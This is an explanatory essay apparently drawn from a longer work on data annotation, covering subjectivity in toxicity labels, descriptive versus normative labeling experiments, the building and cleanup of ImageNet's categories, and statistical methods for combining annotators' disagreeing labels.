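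Official definitions of such labels often mix fact and preference. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the free comment-scoring service Perspective API, calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation (*Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*). Whether people leave is a fact that a website could in principle check by counting, but nobody can check that way whether a comment is unreasonable. For example, a polite comment arguing that people with a certain belief should not be allowed to teach may well drive those people away. Whether it is toxic then depends largely on whether the annotator finds the argument unreasonable, which will depend on what the annotator thinks of the belief.

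Other people don't necessarily share the resulting judgments. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) showed people content that Perspective had rated 90% likely to be toxic, and only half of them agreed (*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) documents that the service nevertheless became the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically in several research fields. So for years, many researchers who reported a text's toxicity were relying on one company's mixture of prediction and evaluation. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

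### Inviting opinions or imposing a policy

Dataset builders can reduce this ambiguity through their instructions to annotators. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that builders should decide whether they want annotators' own beliefs or the consistent application of one policy, and write the instructions accordingly. The paper calls the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. A researcher who studies how people differ over hate speech needs the descriptive approach, which makes the dataset work like a very detailed opinion survey. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its rules needs the prescriptive approach, in which annotators put their beliefs aside and follow the guidelines.

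An experiment can measure how much labels depend on instructions, which fieldwork at annotation companies could not do. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, who all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group got the same question about criteria but only a one-sentence definition.

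In the opinion group, any two annotators gave a post the same label 74% of the time on average. One label was much more common than the other, and the figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. Corrected for chance, the group's agreement was only 0.20 out of a possible 1. With detailed guidelines, raw agreement was 94% and the corrected score was 0.78. The control group did no better than the opinion group, at 73% and 0.15, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about.

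The control group's question was about criteria, not personal feelings, yet the results suggest that people with so little guidance fell back on their own views. Many real datasets may have the same problem. Röttger and colleagues looked at 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse and placed only five firmly on one side or the other. One of the other six had criteria that included whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which an annotator can hardly judge without an opinion.

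The researchers chose only posts that had split earlier annotators two to one, and they put equal numbers of men and women in each group to encourage disagreement. Ordinary comments would therefore probably produce a score higher than 0.20. The comparison between groups is still fair, because everyone labeled the same posts.

When the opinion group labels a post "hateful", the label is a small piece of evidence about what the annotator objects to, whereas in the group with guidelines it is mainly evidence about the guidelines. The high agreement in the second group shows that people can apply a policy without much interference from their own views. Someone who downloads the finished labels may be unable to tell which kind they have. *Let Guidelines Guide You (2024)* points out that annotators usually don't record the guideline behind each label, and proposes that they do. This would show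 where the policy decided the answer, but not why an annotator read a guideline strictly or generously.

### Judging features and judging violations

Even when a policy is clear, a company can choose what to ask annotators. If a school bans short skirts, the company could ask whether the skirt in a photograph is short and let a program apply the ban, or it could tell annotators about the ban and ask whether the outfit breaks it. Logically, the answers should match. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Judging facts, judging norms*.

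Balagopalan and colleagues call a label descriptive if it records whether a feature is present, and normative if it records whether something breaks a rule. Röttger and colleagues use "descriptive" differently. Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of Röttger's approaches as descriptive, since annotators in neither one directly decide that a post violates a policy. This seems a little strict for the group with guidelines, because asking them about "criteria" comes close to asking about a rule. Still, nobody told that group that anything would happen to a post that met the criteria.

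The researchers invented four rules modeled on real ones. An object breaks a rule if it has any of that rule's three features. The last column of the table gives the average difference in the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation.

| Setting | Features that break the rule | Extra violations with descriptive labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (office or school dress code) | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
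| Meal (school food policy) | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Pet (dogs in an apartment building) | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Comment (online forum guidelines) | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

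Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments. For each one, 20 people who had not been told the rule answered yes or no to whether it had each of the three features, and a program recorded a violation if they said yes to any. Another 20 people read the rule, decided whether the photograph or comment broke it, and then indicated which features justified their decision. Including a further condition described below, 3,373 people took part, all through Mechanical Turk.

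Descriptive labels produced more violations in all four settings. For 11 of the 12 features, people who knew the rule were also less likely to report the feature. The same plate of food apparently looked less sugary or fried to people deciding whether a school could serve it.

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each object separately to see how many were affected. The two sets of labels differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. The test counts a difference as significant if it would occur by chance at most 5% of the time, so up to 5% of objects could show a significant difference even if the question had no effect. The 3.5% for comments is therefore not evidence of an effect by itself, but the average over all 2,000 comments did shift significantly. The 37.8% for meals may well be an underestimate, because 20 people per question are enough to detect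 only large differences on a single photograph. Among meals on which the descriptive labelers had disagreed, the figure was 63.3%.

Part of the gap could come from how the program combined the answers. If someone has a 10% chance of wrongly saying yes to each of three features, the chance of at least one wrong yes is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and one wrong yes is enough for the program to record a violation. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the answers about single features differed too.

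People who knew the rule also knew what their judgment was for, and "high skin exposure" means something different at the office than at a party. So Balagopalan and colleagues added a condition in which people answered the feature questions with this context but without the rule. For clothing, they were told that the question was whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school. Their labels still differed significantly from the normative ones on average. The context made no significant difference to the descriptive labels for meals and dogs, and for comments it raised the share of objects with a significant gap between the two kinds of label from about 4% to 10%. In smaller samples, asking about compliance instead of violation had no significant effect, and neither did asking about the features first.

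They hypothesize that people weigh mistakes differently in the two tasks. Wrongly finding a violation may harm the person wearing the skirt, while wrongly calling the skirt short only misdescribes it. The calculation used for pneumonia shows how this could change an answer. Suppose an annotator is 60% sure that a skirt counts as short. If both errors are equally bad, her threshold is 50%, so she should say that it is short. If she thinks a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, her threshold for finding a violation is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, so she should answer that there is no violation.

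The experiment didn't measure how bad people thought each mistake was, so this remains a guess. It fits the finding that close calls tended to go in favor of the accused. It fits less well with the larger gaps for lunches and dogs, since worries about false accusations would presumably matter most when the accused is a person in a photograph or the writer of a comment. Perhaps sugar content and grooming are harder to judge from a picture, which leaves more room for leniency.

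If the hypothesis is right, a normative label, unlike a descriptive one, reflects the annotator's view of how bad it is to accuse someone wrongly. That value judgment would still be very hard to recover from normative labels alone, because a lenient annotator who thinks the skirt is probably short and a strict one who thinks it isn't will both answer "no violation". The researchers could see the leniency only because they also had descriptive labels for the same objects.

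The question labelers were asked also affected the models trained on their answers. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on either descriptive or normative labels, then tested all of them against normative labels for new objects. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. On average, using descriptive labels instead of normative ones reduced accuracy as much as randomly corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model, although results for comments varied considerably from run to run.

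Balagopalan and colleagues suggest some further training on normative labels as one remedy. If leniency about close calls is the main cause, it might be enough to keep the model trained on descriptive labels and raise its cut-off for reporting a violation, much as a hospital can choose its own cut-off for pneumonia. But finding the right cut-off would still require normative labels.

All these accuracy figures treat the normative labels as correct. One could object that the rule bans short skirts, so people who let a short skirt pass have misapplied it, and the harsher model is more faithful to the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues answer that it is an open question whether good judgment means settling the facts first and then applying logic. They note that juries usually give a verdict without first reporting separate findings of fact. If a system is meant to decide cases as people would,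 direct human verdicts are the natural target. The objection is stronger when a rule sets a measurable limit, such as a skirt length in centimeters, because leniency is then just a measurement error.

The experiment has other limits. All participants came from one crowdsourcing platform, the rules were invented, and harsh judgments had no consequences for real students or dog owners. The researchers picked objects in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary datasets. The classifiers, ResNet-50 and ALBERT, are much smaller than current language models, which could be given the written rule directly. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that companies routinely train systems for normative decisions on factual labels, but companies disclose too little about their labeling to confirm this.

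A related problem affects NormAd-ETI, a test that asks language models whether an everyday action is acceptable, unacceptable or neither in a given culture. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, point out that this single answer combines two decisions, whether a norm applies to the situation and whether the action conforms to it. When they tested the two separately and gave models only the name of a country, judgments about whether a norm applied fell to nearly chance level, while judgments about conformity stayed well above it. The combined score tracked the conformity judgments and so hid the failure. Their audit tested models, so it doesn't replicate the experiment with human annotators. But annotators face the same two decisions when they label a comment under a policy, and one who answers "not offensive" may find the comment harmless or may think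 that the policy doesn't cover it.

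## Whose judgments does ImageNet contain?

Annotators have much less room for opinion when deciding whether a photograph shows a fountain than when deciding whether a comment is offensive. Most labels in ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the progress in computer vision since 2010, are like "fountain". But the same procedure also produced the label "snob" for a photograph of a woman asleep on a plane. ImageNet's builders published a description of the procedure, and other researchers have repeated parts of it, so we can work out who decided what.

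### From a dictionary to a dataset

ImageNet's builders wanted pictures for most English nouns, and they took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling by hand in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms under a shared definition and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, in which a greyhound is a type of dog and a dog is a type of mammal. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 of these categories by August 2014.

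To find candidate images, the builders sent each category's synonyms to several search engines. They sometimes added a word from a broader category, as in "whippet dog", and they translated the queries into languages such as Chinese and Spanish. Each image's proposed label was the category they had searched for. Search engines in 2009 relied mostly on captions and tags, and only about 10% of their results were right.

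Workers on Mechanical Turk then checked the results. A worker saw one category's definition, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of candidate images, and clicked on every image that contained the object. The instructions said to ignore clutter and other objects. Nobody asked the workers to name what an image showed, and they didn't know what the other categories were.

ImageNet's builders required different levels of agreement among workers for different categories. At least ten workers voted on a sample of each category's images, and a program used those votes to estimate how much agreement the remaining images needed. An image might need five voters to be labeled "Burmese cat" but fewer to be labeled "cat".

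*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, reports that about 49,000 people in 167 countries labeled ImageNet. But they could answer only yes or no when asked whether an image fit a category that somebody else had chosen. The data could not record their opinions about which things deserve a category, or which object in a picture matters most.

Most research uses a much smaller part of ImageNet, the 1,000 categories and roughly 1.2 million training images of an annual competition that began in 2010. The organizers first drew categories at random and removed obscure ones. In 2011 they dropped some, such as "New Zealand beach", because the contest now included drawing a box around the object. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test whether programs could distinguish very similar things.

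The list has had 120 dog breeds ever since. Anyone who inferred human interests from it would overestimate how much people care about terriers, which account for 24 of the breeds. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) ask whether the list reflects human experience in general or the perspective of dog owners. The organizers' own explanation is that they needed a harder test.

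Sometimes the images in a category match what the search engine returned rather than WordNet's definition. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but the photographs in that category show sunglasses, which also have a category of their own. "Tiger cat" should contain striped domestic cats, but Kisel and colleagues estimate that nearly a quarter of its training images show tigers, which workers apparently accepted as matching the label.

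### Several right answers

The competition's winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the classification contest then ended. A program had five guesses per image and was counted right if any of them matched the label. A trained human gets about 5% wrong on the same test, so people sometimes called the winners from 2015 onward superhuman. These scores measure how well a program predicts the recorded label. Two studies in 2020 checked how well the recorded labels match what people see.

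Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, took ten images from each of the 1,000 categories. For each image, they collected guesses from ten models, added ImageNet's label, and asked workers the original yes-or-no question about every candidate. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's. If the search engine had proposed the other label for one of these images, the workers would probably have approved that one instead.

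A new group of workers then saw the most plausible labels side by side. They chose one label for each object in the image and said which object was the main one. Of the 10,000 images, 2,156 contained objects from more than one category, and in 650 of these the majority chose a main object other than the one ImageNet labels. For example, an image may have the label "pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet) although the military uniform below it is more prominent.

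Models trained on ImageNet still predicted the recorded label for these 650 images much more often than picking one of the objects at random would have. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the models use regularities people don't notice. For instance, photographs in the "pickelhaube" category often contain uniforms, while photographs in the "military uniform" category seldom contain the helmet. A picture with both therefore probably came from a search for "pickelhaube", and a model can learn to predict that label.

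Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They reassessed all 50,000 images in the validation set, which researchers use to compare models, and kept the original label wherever six models all agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged each label proposed by the models or ImageNet. About 29% of the relabeled images had more than one acceptable label, because they contained several objects or because two categories meant the same thing, like "laptop" and "notebook".

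Photographs labeled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories too. A model that chose at random among the correct answers would match ImageNet's label on 29.9% of these photographs, while two of the best models matched it on 71.1%. Training can therefore recover a hidden cause of the labels, which is the kind of thing the middle claim requires, although the hidden cause here was a search query.

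The original labels agreed with the new ones on 90.02% of images, while the best single model scored 90.55%. A model can be more accurate than its training labels because scattered mistakes partly cancel out over a million examples. The model's lead is small, though, and the raters could accept only labels that a model or ImageNet had suggested.

Beyer and colleagues describe this as models getting better at predicting "human preferences", but the raters were asked what was in each image, not what they wanted. They were told to answer yes if they were 95% sure the object was in the image, no if they were 95% sure it wasn't, and "maybe" otherwise. A rater who accepts "zucchini" and rejects "cucumber" is expressing a belief about a vegetable. The 95% cut-off is closer to a value judgment, but the researchers chose it, not the raters.

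Researchers are still relabeling these images. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier attempts and found that 57.2% of the validation set had been reviewed by more than one study, but that the studies fully agreed on only 33% of the whole set. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026) presents new labels for the whole set by seven trained annotators. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

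The number of images with several correct labels depends heavily on the instructions, as the figures that Volkov and colleagues collected show.

| Relabeling | What annotators labeled | Images with more than one label |
|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | Any proposed label they were 95% sure of | 14.9% of 50,000 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Each distinct object, from a short list | 21.6% of 10,000 |
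| Volkov and colleagues | At first every object, later those that stand out at first sight | 33.3% of 50,000 |

Volkov and colleagues changed their instructions partway through because the answers had come to depend on how hard each annotator looked. They had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance but couldn't, because new borderline cases kept turning up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun.

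Their results also show how much a model absorbs from the original labels. EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, scored 91.33% on the old labels and 91.38% on the new ones. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2026, rose from 72.54% to 77.64%. On images with a single correct label, EVA-02 scored 97% to GPT-5.4's 81% where the annotators had confirmed ImageNet's label, but 36% to GPT-5.4's 46% where they had overturned it. EVA-02 had probably learned some quirks of ImageNet's labeling. The annotators could see other models' predictions while they worked, which may have biased the new labels somewhat toward models like GPT-5.4.

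### The person categories

Only three of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet competition are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full ImageNet had 2,832 such categories, containing about 8.3% of its images. The media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen described some of these images and their labels in *Excavating AI* (September 2019). A photograph of a smiling woman in a bikini was labeled "slattern, slut, slovenly woman, trollop". A child in sunglasses was labeled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", and a young man drinking beer was labeled "alcoholic".

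Crawford and Paglen also object to labels that aren't insults. Nouns range from concrete to abstract and from descriptive to judgmental, but ImageNet treated them all alike. Labeling photographs "debtor" only makes sense if debt is visible in a person's appearance. ImageNet even had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, though a promotion doesn't change how someone looks. Crawford and Paglen compare this labeling to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces, and argue that deleting offensive terms would not fix the problem.

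Crawford and Paglen released ImageNet Roulette, a website with a classifier trained only on the person categories, to make the labels visible. When visitors uploaded a photograph, a program looked for faces and the classifier labeled each one. The results were often insulting, as they intended. ImageNet Roulette was giving the kind of answer it had been trained to give, whereas the photo classifier that labeled people as gorillas had made a mistake by its builders' own standards.

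ImageNet Roulette shows that a classifier will learn to label faces "debtor" or "loser" if somebody supplies examples, even if the examples have nothing to do with debt or failure. It does not show how ordinary image classifiers treated people, because its makers chose the most troubling part of the data and most research used the competition categories instead.

ImageNet's maintainers had begun their own review a year earlier and disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. They summarized the results online two days before the date on Crawford and Paglen's essay. In the full paper, *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) explain how such labels had passed the original checks. In 2009 the builders had removed categories that WordNet's definitions marked as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or a "slur", so they relied on WordNet's compilers to have marked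 every insult. The voting rule required more agreement for categories that are hard to see, but a category stayed in the dataset if even a few of its images passed. Workers also tend to say yes when asked whether a picture contains something.

Search engines made this worse by returning the most distinctive images. Yang and colleagues write in their online summary that the category "Bahamian" contained mostly people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. The workers had good reason to click yes on each photograph, but together their correct answers produced a misleading picture of Bahamians.

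### Rating the categories

Yang and colleagues decided which categories to keep by collecting more labels, this time for the categories themselves. Twelve graduate students in their department, from four countries, first marked each of the 2,832 categories as safe, sensitive or offensive. Slurs and profanity counted as offensive. Sensitive terms were those that could hurt if misapplied, including religions, nationalities, political parties and unflattering words like "thief". One test in the instructions was whether "you wouldn't like it if the label is applied to you".

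The students marked 1,593 categories as sensitive or offensive, including some that aren't insults, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist". Yang and colleagues had told them to err on the side of caution and to mark a category if they could think of any reason against including it. Every row of the spreadsheet even started out with the code for "offensive". The researchers considered it much worse to keep a harmful category than to lose a harmless one, which is the same reasoning as flagging a patient at a 1% chance of pneumonia. A student who followed their instructions would mark many words that she didn't personally object to.

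Workers on Mechanical Turk then rated the other 1,239 categories for "imageability", a measure from psychology of how easily a word brings a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in categories whose ratings they considered obvious, such as 5 for "skier" and 1 for "agnostic". They excluded everyone whose typical error on these (the root mean square) was 2 or more. This rule would have excluded a worker who answered 3 every time, since each answer would have been off by exactly 2.

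For each category, the researchers kept collecting ratings until three in a row fell within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones. This took about nine ratings on average. After looking through the results, they recommended keeping only categories with an average of at least 4. The cut-off removed 1,081 categories, including "bookworm" (3.77), and left 158, including "cashier" (4.20).

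Yang and colleagues acknowledge that how easily people can picture something differs from whether a photograph can show it. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, though nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. Perhaps the raters were picturing their own daughters. "Cotter", a word for a Scottish Highland peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36, probably because fewer raters knew the word "cotter". The ratings therefore depend partly on the raters' families and vocabularies.

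The online summary describes an earlier round of ratings that also covered the sensitive categories. In that round, 219 categories scored above 4, which suggests roughly 60 easily pictured categories were removed only because the students had marked them as sensitive.

Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier on 143 of the categories that the students had marked safe. It was right 63.8% of the time on categories that raters found easy to picture and 53.0% on the rest. One exception was "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, which raters found hard to picture but the classifier got right 89% of the time. The search engines had returned many pictures of ancient artifacts, some without any people, which are easy to tell apart from photographs of skiers and cashiers.

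Yang and colleagues found that women and people with dark skin were underrepresented in the remaining categories, and proposed a tool that would remove images until the groups were balanced. But they thought the user should decide what counted as balanced, such as whether a "programmer" category should have equal numbers of men and women or match the real profession.

### Is sorting people the mistake?

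The cleaned version of ImageNet appeared in 2021 with 19,167 categories. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, argue that it keeps the original fault, which they call automated essentialism, the assumption that a person's identity is fixed and visible, so that an outsider can assign it from a photograph. Among the 158 remaining categories of people, they found "friend" and "stranger". Both words describe a relation between two people, and "stranger" could apply to anyone.

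They also criticize the two ratings, saying that the paper never defines "safe" and so leaves unclear for whom the images are supposed to be safe. The category "sleeper" includes people asleep on trains who don't know they were photographed, and "birth" includes graphic pictures of women in labor. The students judged only the words, although Luccioni and Crawford write that they judged images. This makes the criticism stronger, because "birth" is a harmless word and nobody in that review looked at the pictures in that category.

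The charge of essentialism fits "grandma" and "friend" better than it fits "skier". The label "skier" can simply describe what someone in a photograph is doing, and a rescue service might have a good reason to want it. Yang and colleagues raise a similar doubt when they ask whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball", and they warn that even a safe label may be impossible or unethical to infer from a picture. The two sides disagree mainly about whether better filtering can ever be enough.

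The cleanup also had little effect on practice. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models from a popular online library, all trained on some version of the full ImageNet. Only one used the 2021 version, although 20 of them were newer than that version. The others used older copies or versions that companies made for themselves.

In *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), Lyons accuses Crawford and Paglen of contradicting themselves on informed consent by objecting to the use of people's photographs without permission and then exhibiting photographs of faces in galleries. Lyons also finds serious flaws in their account of training sets. A follow-up, *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), disputes what they wrote about JAFFE, a collection of Japanese women's facial expressions that Lyons helped to create. According to Lyons, Crawford and Paglen showed these pictures without asking, in breach of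 the terms of use, and later republished their essay almost unchanged in a peer-reviewed journal.

Lyons has a personal stake in how people describe JAFFE, but he also knows better than most how it was made. If the complaint about consent is right, it weakens Crawford and Paglen's standing to lecture others about consent. It has less bearing on ImageNet's person categories, because the evidence about those doesn't depend on the essay. ImageNet's own maintainers reviewed the categories and recommended removing 94% of them.

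### Whose disapproval is it?

Someone who calls a stranger a "slattern" is condemning her, but it is hard to find anyone in ImageNet's history who must have made that judgment. WordNet's compilers recorded that English speakers use the word. ImageNet's builders collected pictures for thousands of nouns at once. Whoever posted the photograph may have captioned it as an insult, as a joke, or to sell it as a stock picture. The workers were paid to decide whether pictures fit a definition.

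The weak claim still holds. The category exists because generations of English speakers disapproved of certain women strongly enough to need a word for them, and because ImageNet's builders judged that nearly any noun was worth illustrating. But the label is poor evidence of what anyone prefers, because everyone involved could have found the word repugnant and still produced the same label by doing the job as described. The label "apple" is likewise poor evidence of who likes apples.

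A researcher with thousands of such photographs might learn what kind of woman people online call a slattern. That finding about prejudice would partly support the middle claim. But it would still be unclear whose prejudice it was, because the captions, the search engines' rankings and the workers' votes all helped select the pictures, and the dataset doesn't separate their effects.

ImageNet Roulette poses a problem for the strong claim. Its classifier learned to apply the insulting labels to visitors, but Crawford and Paglen used it to discredit those labels.

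The clearest value judgments in ImageNet's history are the students' decisions about which categories were unacceptable, but a model trained on the cleaned version has no access to them. "Redneck" was removed because people might find it insulting, and "epidemiologist" because nobody can recognize one by sight. Both words are missing from the remaining data, just like any noun that the builders never illustrated.

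## What is assumed when disagreement is treated as error?

ImageNet's builders settled disagreements between workers by counting votes, as the builders of many other datasets do. The outvoted answers are then treated as label noise, meaning recorded labels that differ from the correct ones. This assumes that correct labels exist, which is easy to accept for photographs of fountains. But people also disagree because they read a comment differently or judge it by different standards. Researchers call this human label variation, and the standard ways of combining labels treat it as noise too.

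### Votes and agreement

Suppose five annotators each label 80% of comments correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority will then be right about 94% of the time, more often than any one of them. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, so voting makes the labels less accurate. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than a single annotator.

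Volkov and colleagues warn that voting reduces random errors but leaves systematic ones in place. One ImageNet photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, which they confirmed by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The two species look almost identical to non-experts, so more votes from non-experts would probably not have corrected the label.

Dataset builders often judge the quality of labels by how well annotators agree. Suppose five annotators judge ten comments. All five agree that three are offensive and three are not. The other four comments use a reclaimed slur, a word that outsiders used against a group and that members of the group now use for themselves. Three annotators mark these four "offensive", and two mark them "not offensive".

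Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two annotators and corrects for chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of comments on which the two agree, and C is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random but kept their usual proportion of each answer. One of the three and one of the two dissenters agree on six comments out of ten, so A is 0.6. The first says "offensive" 70% of the time and the second 30%. By chance, both would say "offensive" on 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of comments and "not offensive" on 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, so C is 0.42. Kappa is therefore (0.6 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or about 0.31.

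A builder who saw this number would suspect a problem, but the cause could be vague instructions, a careless annotator or a real difference of opinion. Kappa also doesn't show who is right, since the two dissenters have a kappa of 1 with each other, and so do any two of the other three. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly. Accurate annotators can also have a low kappa. If 95% of comments are harmless and two annotators are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, they agree on 82% of comments, but their kappa is only 0.25 because chance alone would give about 76% agreement.

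### Estimating each annotator's errors

Several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when the true answers are unknown. In their model, every item has a hidden true label, and every annotator has an error table that lists how often they give each answer for each true label.

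Neither the true labels nor the error tables are known, so the method estimates each from the other. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and fills in the error tables by counting as if that guess were correct. It then uses the tables to work out the probable true labels, and keeps alternating between the two calculations.

Let s(k) be the share of comments whose true label is k, and let eⱼ(k, l) be the probability that annotator j answers l when the true label is k. If five annotators give a comment the answers a₁ to a₅, the probability that its true label is k is

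P(k) = s(k) × e₁(k, a₁) × e₂(k, a₂) × … × e₅(k, a₅) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same product over all possible labels, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The other calculation updates the tables and the shares:

eⱼ(k, l) = (sum of P(k) over the comments that j labeled l) / (sum of P(k) over all comments),

s(k) = average of P(k) over all comments.

The two calculations repeat until the numbers stop changing. The result depends somewhat on the starting guess, because the procedure finds only a locally best answer, as *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) notes.

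Unlike a majority vote, the model can favor a label that only a minority of annotators chose. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators put an item in category 1 and a third puts it in category 2. Only 20% of items belong to category 1, and the first two annotators often choose it wrongly. Multiplying each category's share of items by the probabilities of the three annotators' labels gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for category 2. The probability of category 1 is therefore only 11%, although most of the annotators chose it. When annotators really differ in skill, this clearly improves on voting. Passonneau and Carpenter used the model on crowdsourced labels for the meanings of 45 words, and it gave most labels high certainty at less than half the cost of trained annotators.

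The model is still in use. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies it to labels from two language models. Two annotators' answers alone are not enough to determine both error tables, and the study starts the procedure from 400 human labels.

### Two dissenters and a reclaimed slur

On the ten comments, the majority vote gives seven offensive comments and three harmless ones, so s("offensive") starts at 0.7. The three annotators in the majority match these labels every time, and their error tables show no mistakes. Each dissenter gets this table:

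| True label | Answers "offensive" | Answers "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (7 comments) | 3/7 | 4/7 |
| Not offensive (3 comments) | 0 | 1 |

The next step recalculates the probabilities for the four comments with the slur. If such a comment is offensive, the product is 0.7 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 4/7 × 4/7, or about 0.23. If it isn't, the product is 0.3 × 0 × 0 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0, because the majority's error tables give a false "offensive" a probability of 0. Each of the four comments is now offensive with probability 1, and the procedure stops. Its final estimate is that seven comments are offensive and that each dissenter missed four of them.

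The procedure can also converge on a second solution, in which the dissenters are right and only three comments are offensive. Each of the other three annotators has then wrongly labeled four harmless comments offensive. The recorded answers are about 119 times less probable under this solution, and the only reason is that it treats three annotators as unreliable instead of two.

Both solutions assume that each comment has one true label, the same for everybody. Under that assumption, any disagreement means someone made a mistake, and the calculation can only determine who, even if all five annotators answered correctly by their own standards.

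The model makes two further assumptions that look doubtful here. The first is that annotators' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies as its key assumption. If each dissenter had independently missed offensive comments at a rate of 4/7, the two would have given matching answers on all seven less than 1% of the time. The second is that an annotator has the same chance of error on every comment with the same true label. If one dissenter's four misses had fallen at random among the seven comments, the chance of hitting exactly the four with the slur would have been 1 in 35. The model can't take the slur into account because its only input is the annotators' answers.

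Treating the dissenters as mistaken also reduces the weight of their later labels. Practitioners usually add a small number to every count so that no probability is exactly zero. Suppose they add 1, and then one annotator from the majority marks a new comment "offensive" while both dissenters mark it "not offensive". The model gives the comment about an 81% probability of being offensive, so one annotator outweighs two. This happens even for comments without slurs, on which the dissenters had agreed with everyone else. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) makes the general point that majority voting is more robust than the Dawid–Skene method when the model of errors is wrong.

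A researcher could test the possible explanations by choosing more comments for the annotators to label. If the dissenters are careless, they should also miss some insults that don't contain the slur. If they don't know that the word is a slur, they should mark it "not offensive" even when a stranger shouts it at someone. If they are distinguishing reclaimed uses from attacks, they should mark only the attacks "offensive". The researcher could also tell all five annotators who wrote each comment and for whom. If the majority then changed their answers, they had been missing a fact, but if nobody changed, ignorance of that fact can't explain the split.

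Annotators' predictions of each other's answers are also useful. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) uses them as extra data. A dissenter who correctly predicts that most people will say "offensive" probably understands how others react to the word and disagrees with them. Researchers can also ask the same annotator again later, or check whether dissent correlates with group membership or outlook.

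Statistical models can also drop the assumption of a single truth. Cultural consensus theory estimates a group's shared answers and, at the same time, how well each member knows them. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) uses a version that allows several sets of shared answers. With two sets, such a model could explain all fifty answers in the example without treating any as a mistake. But it would fit equally well if the two dissenters had misunderstood the word in the same way, so a good fit would not show that both groups are right.

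### Labels that are simply wrong

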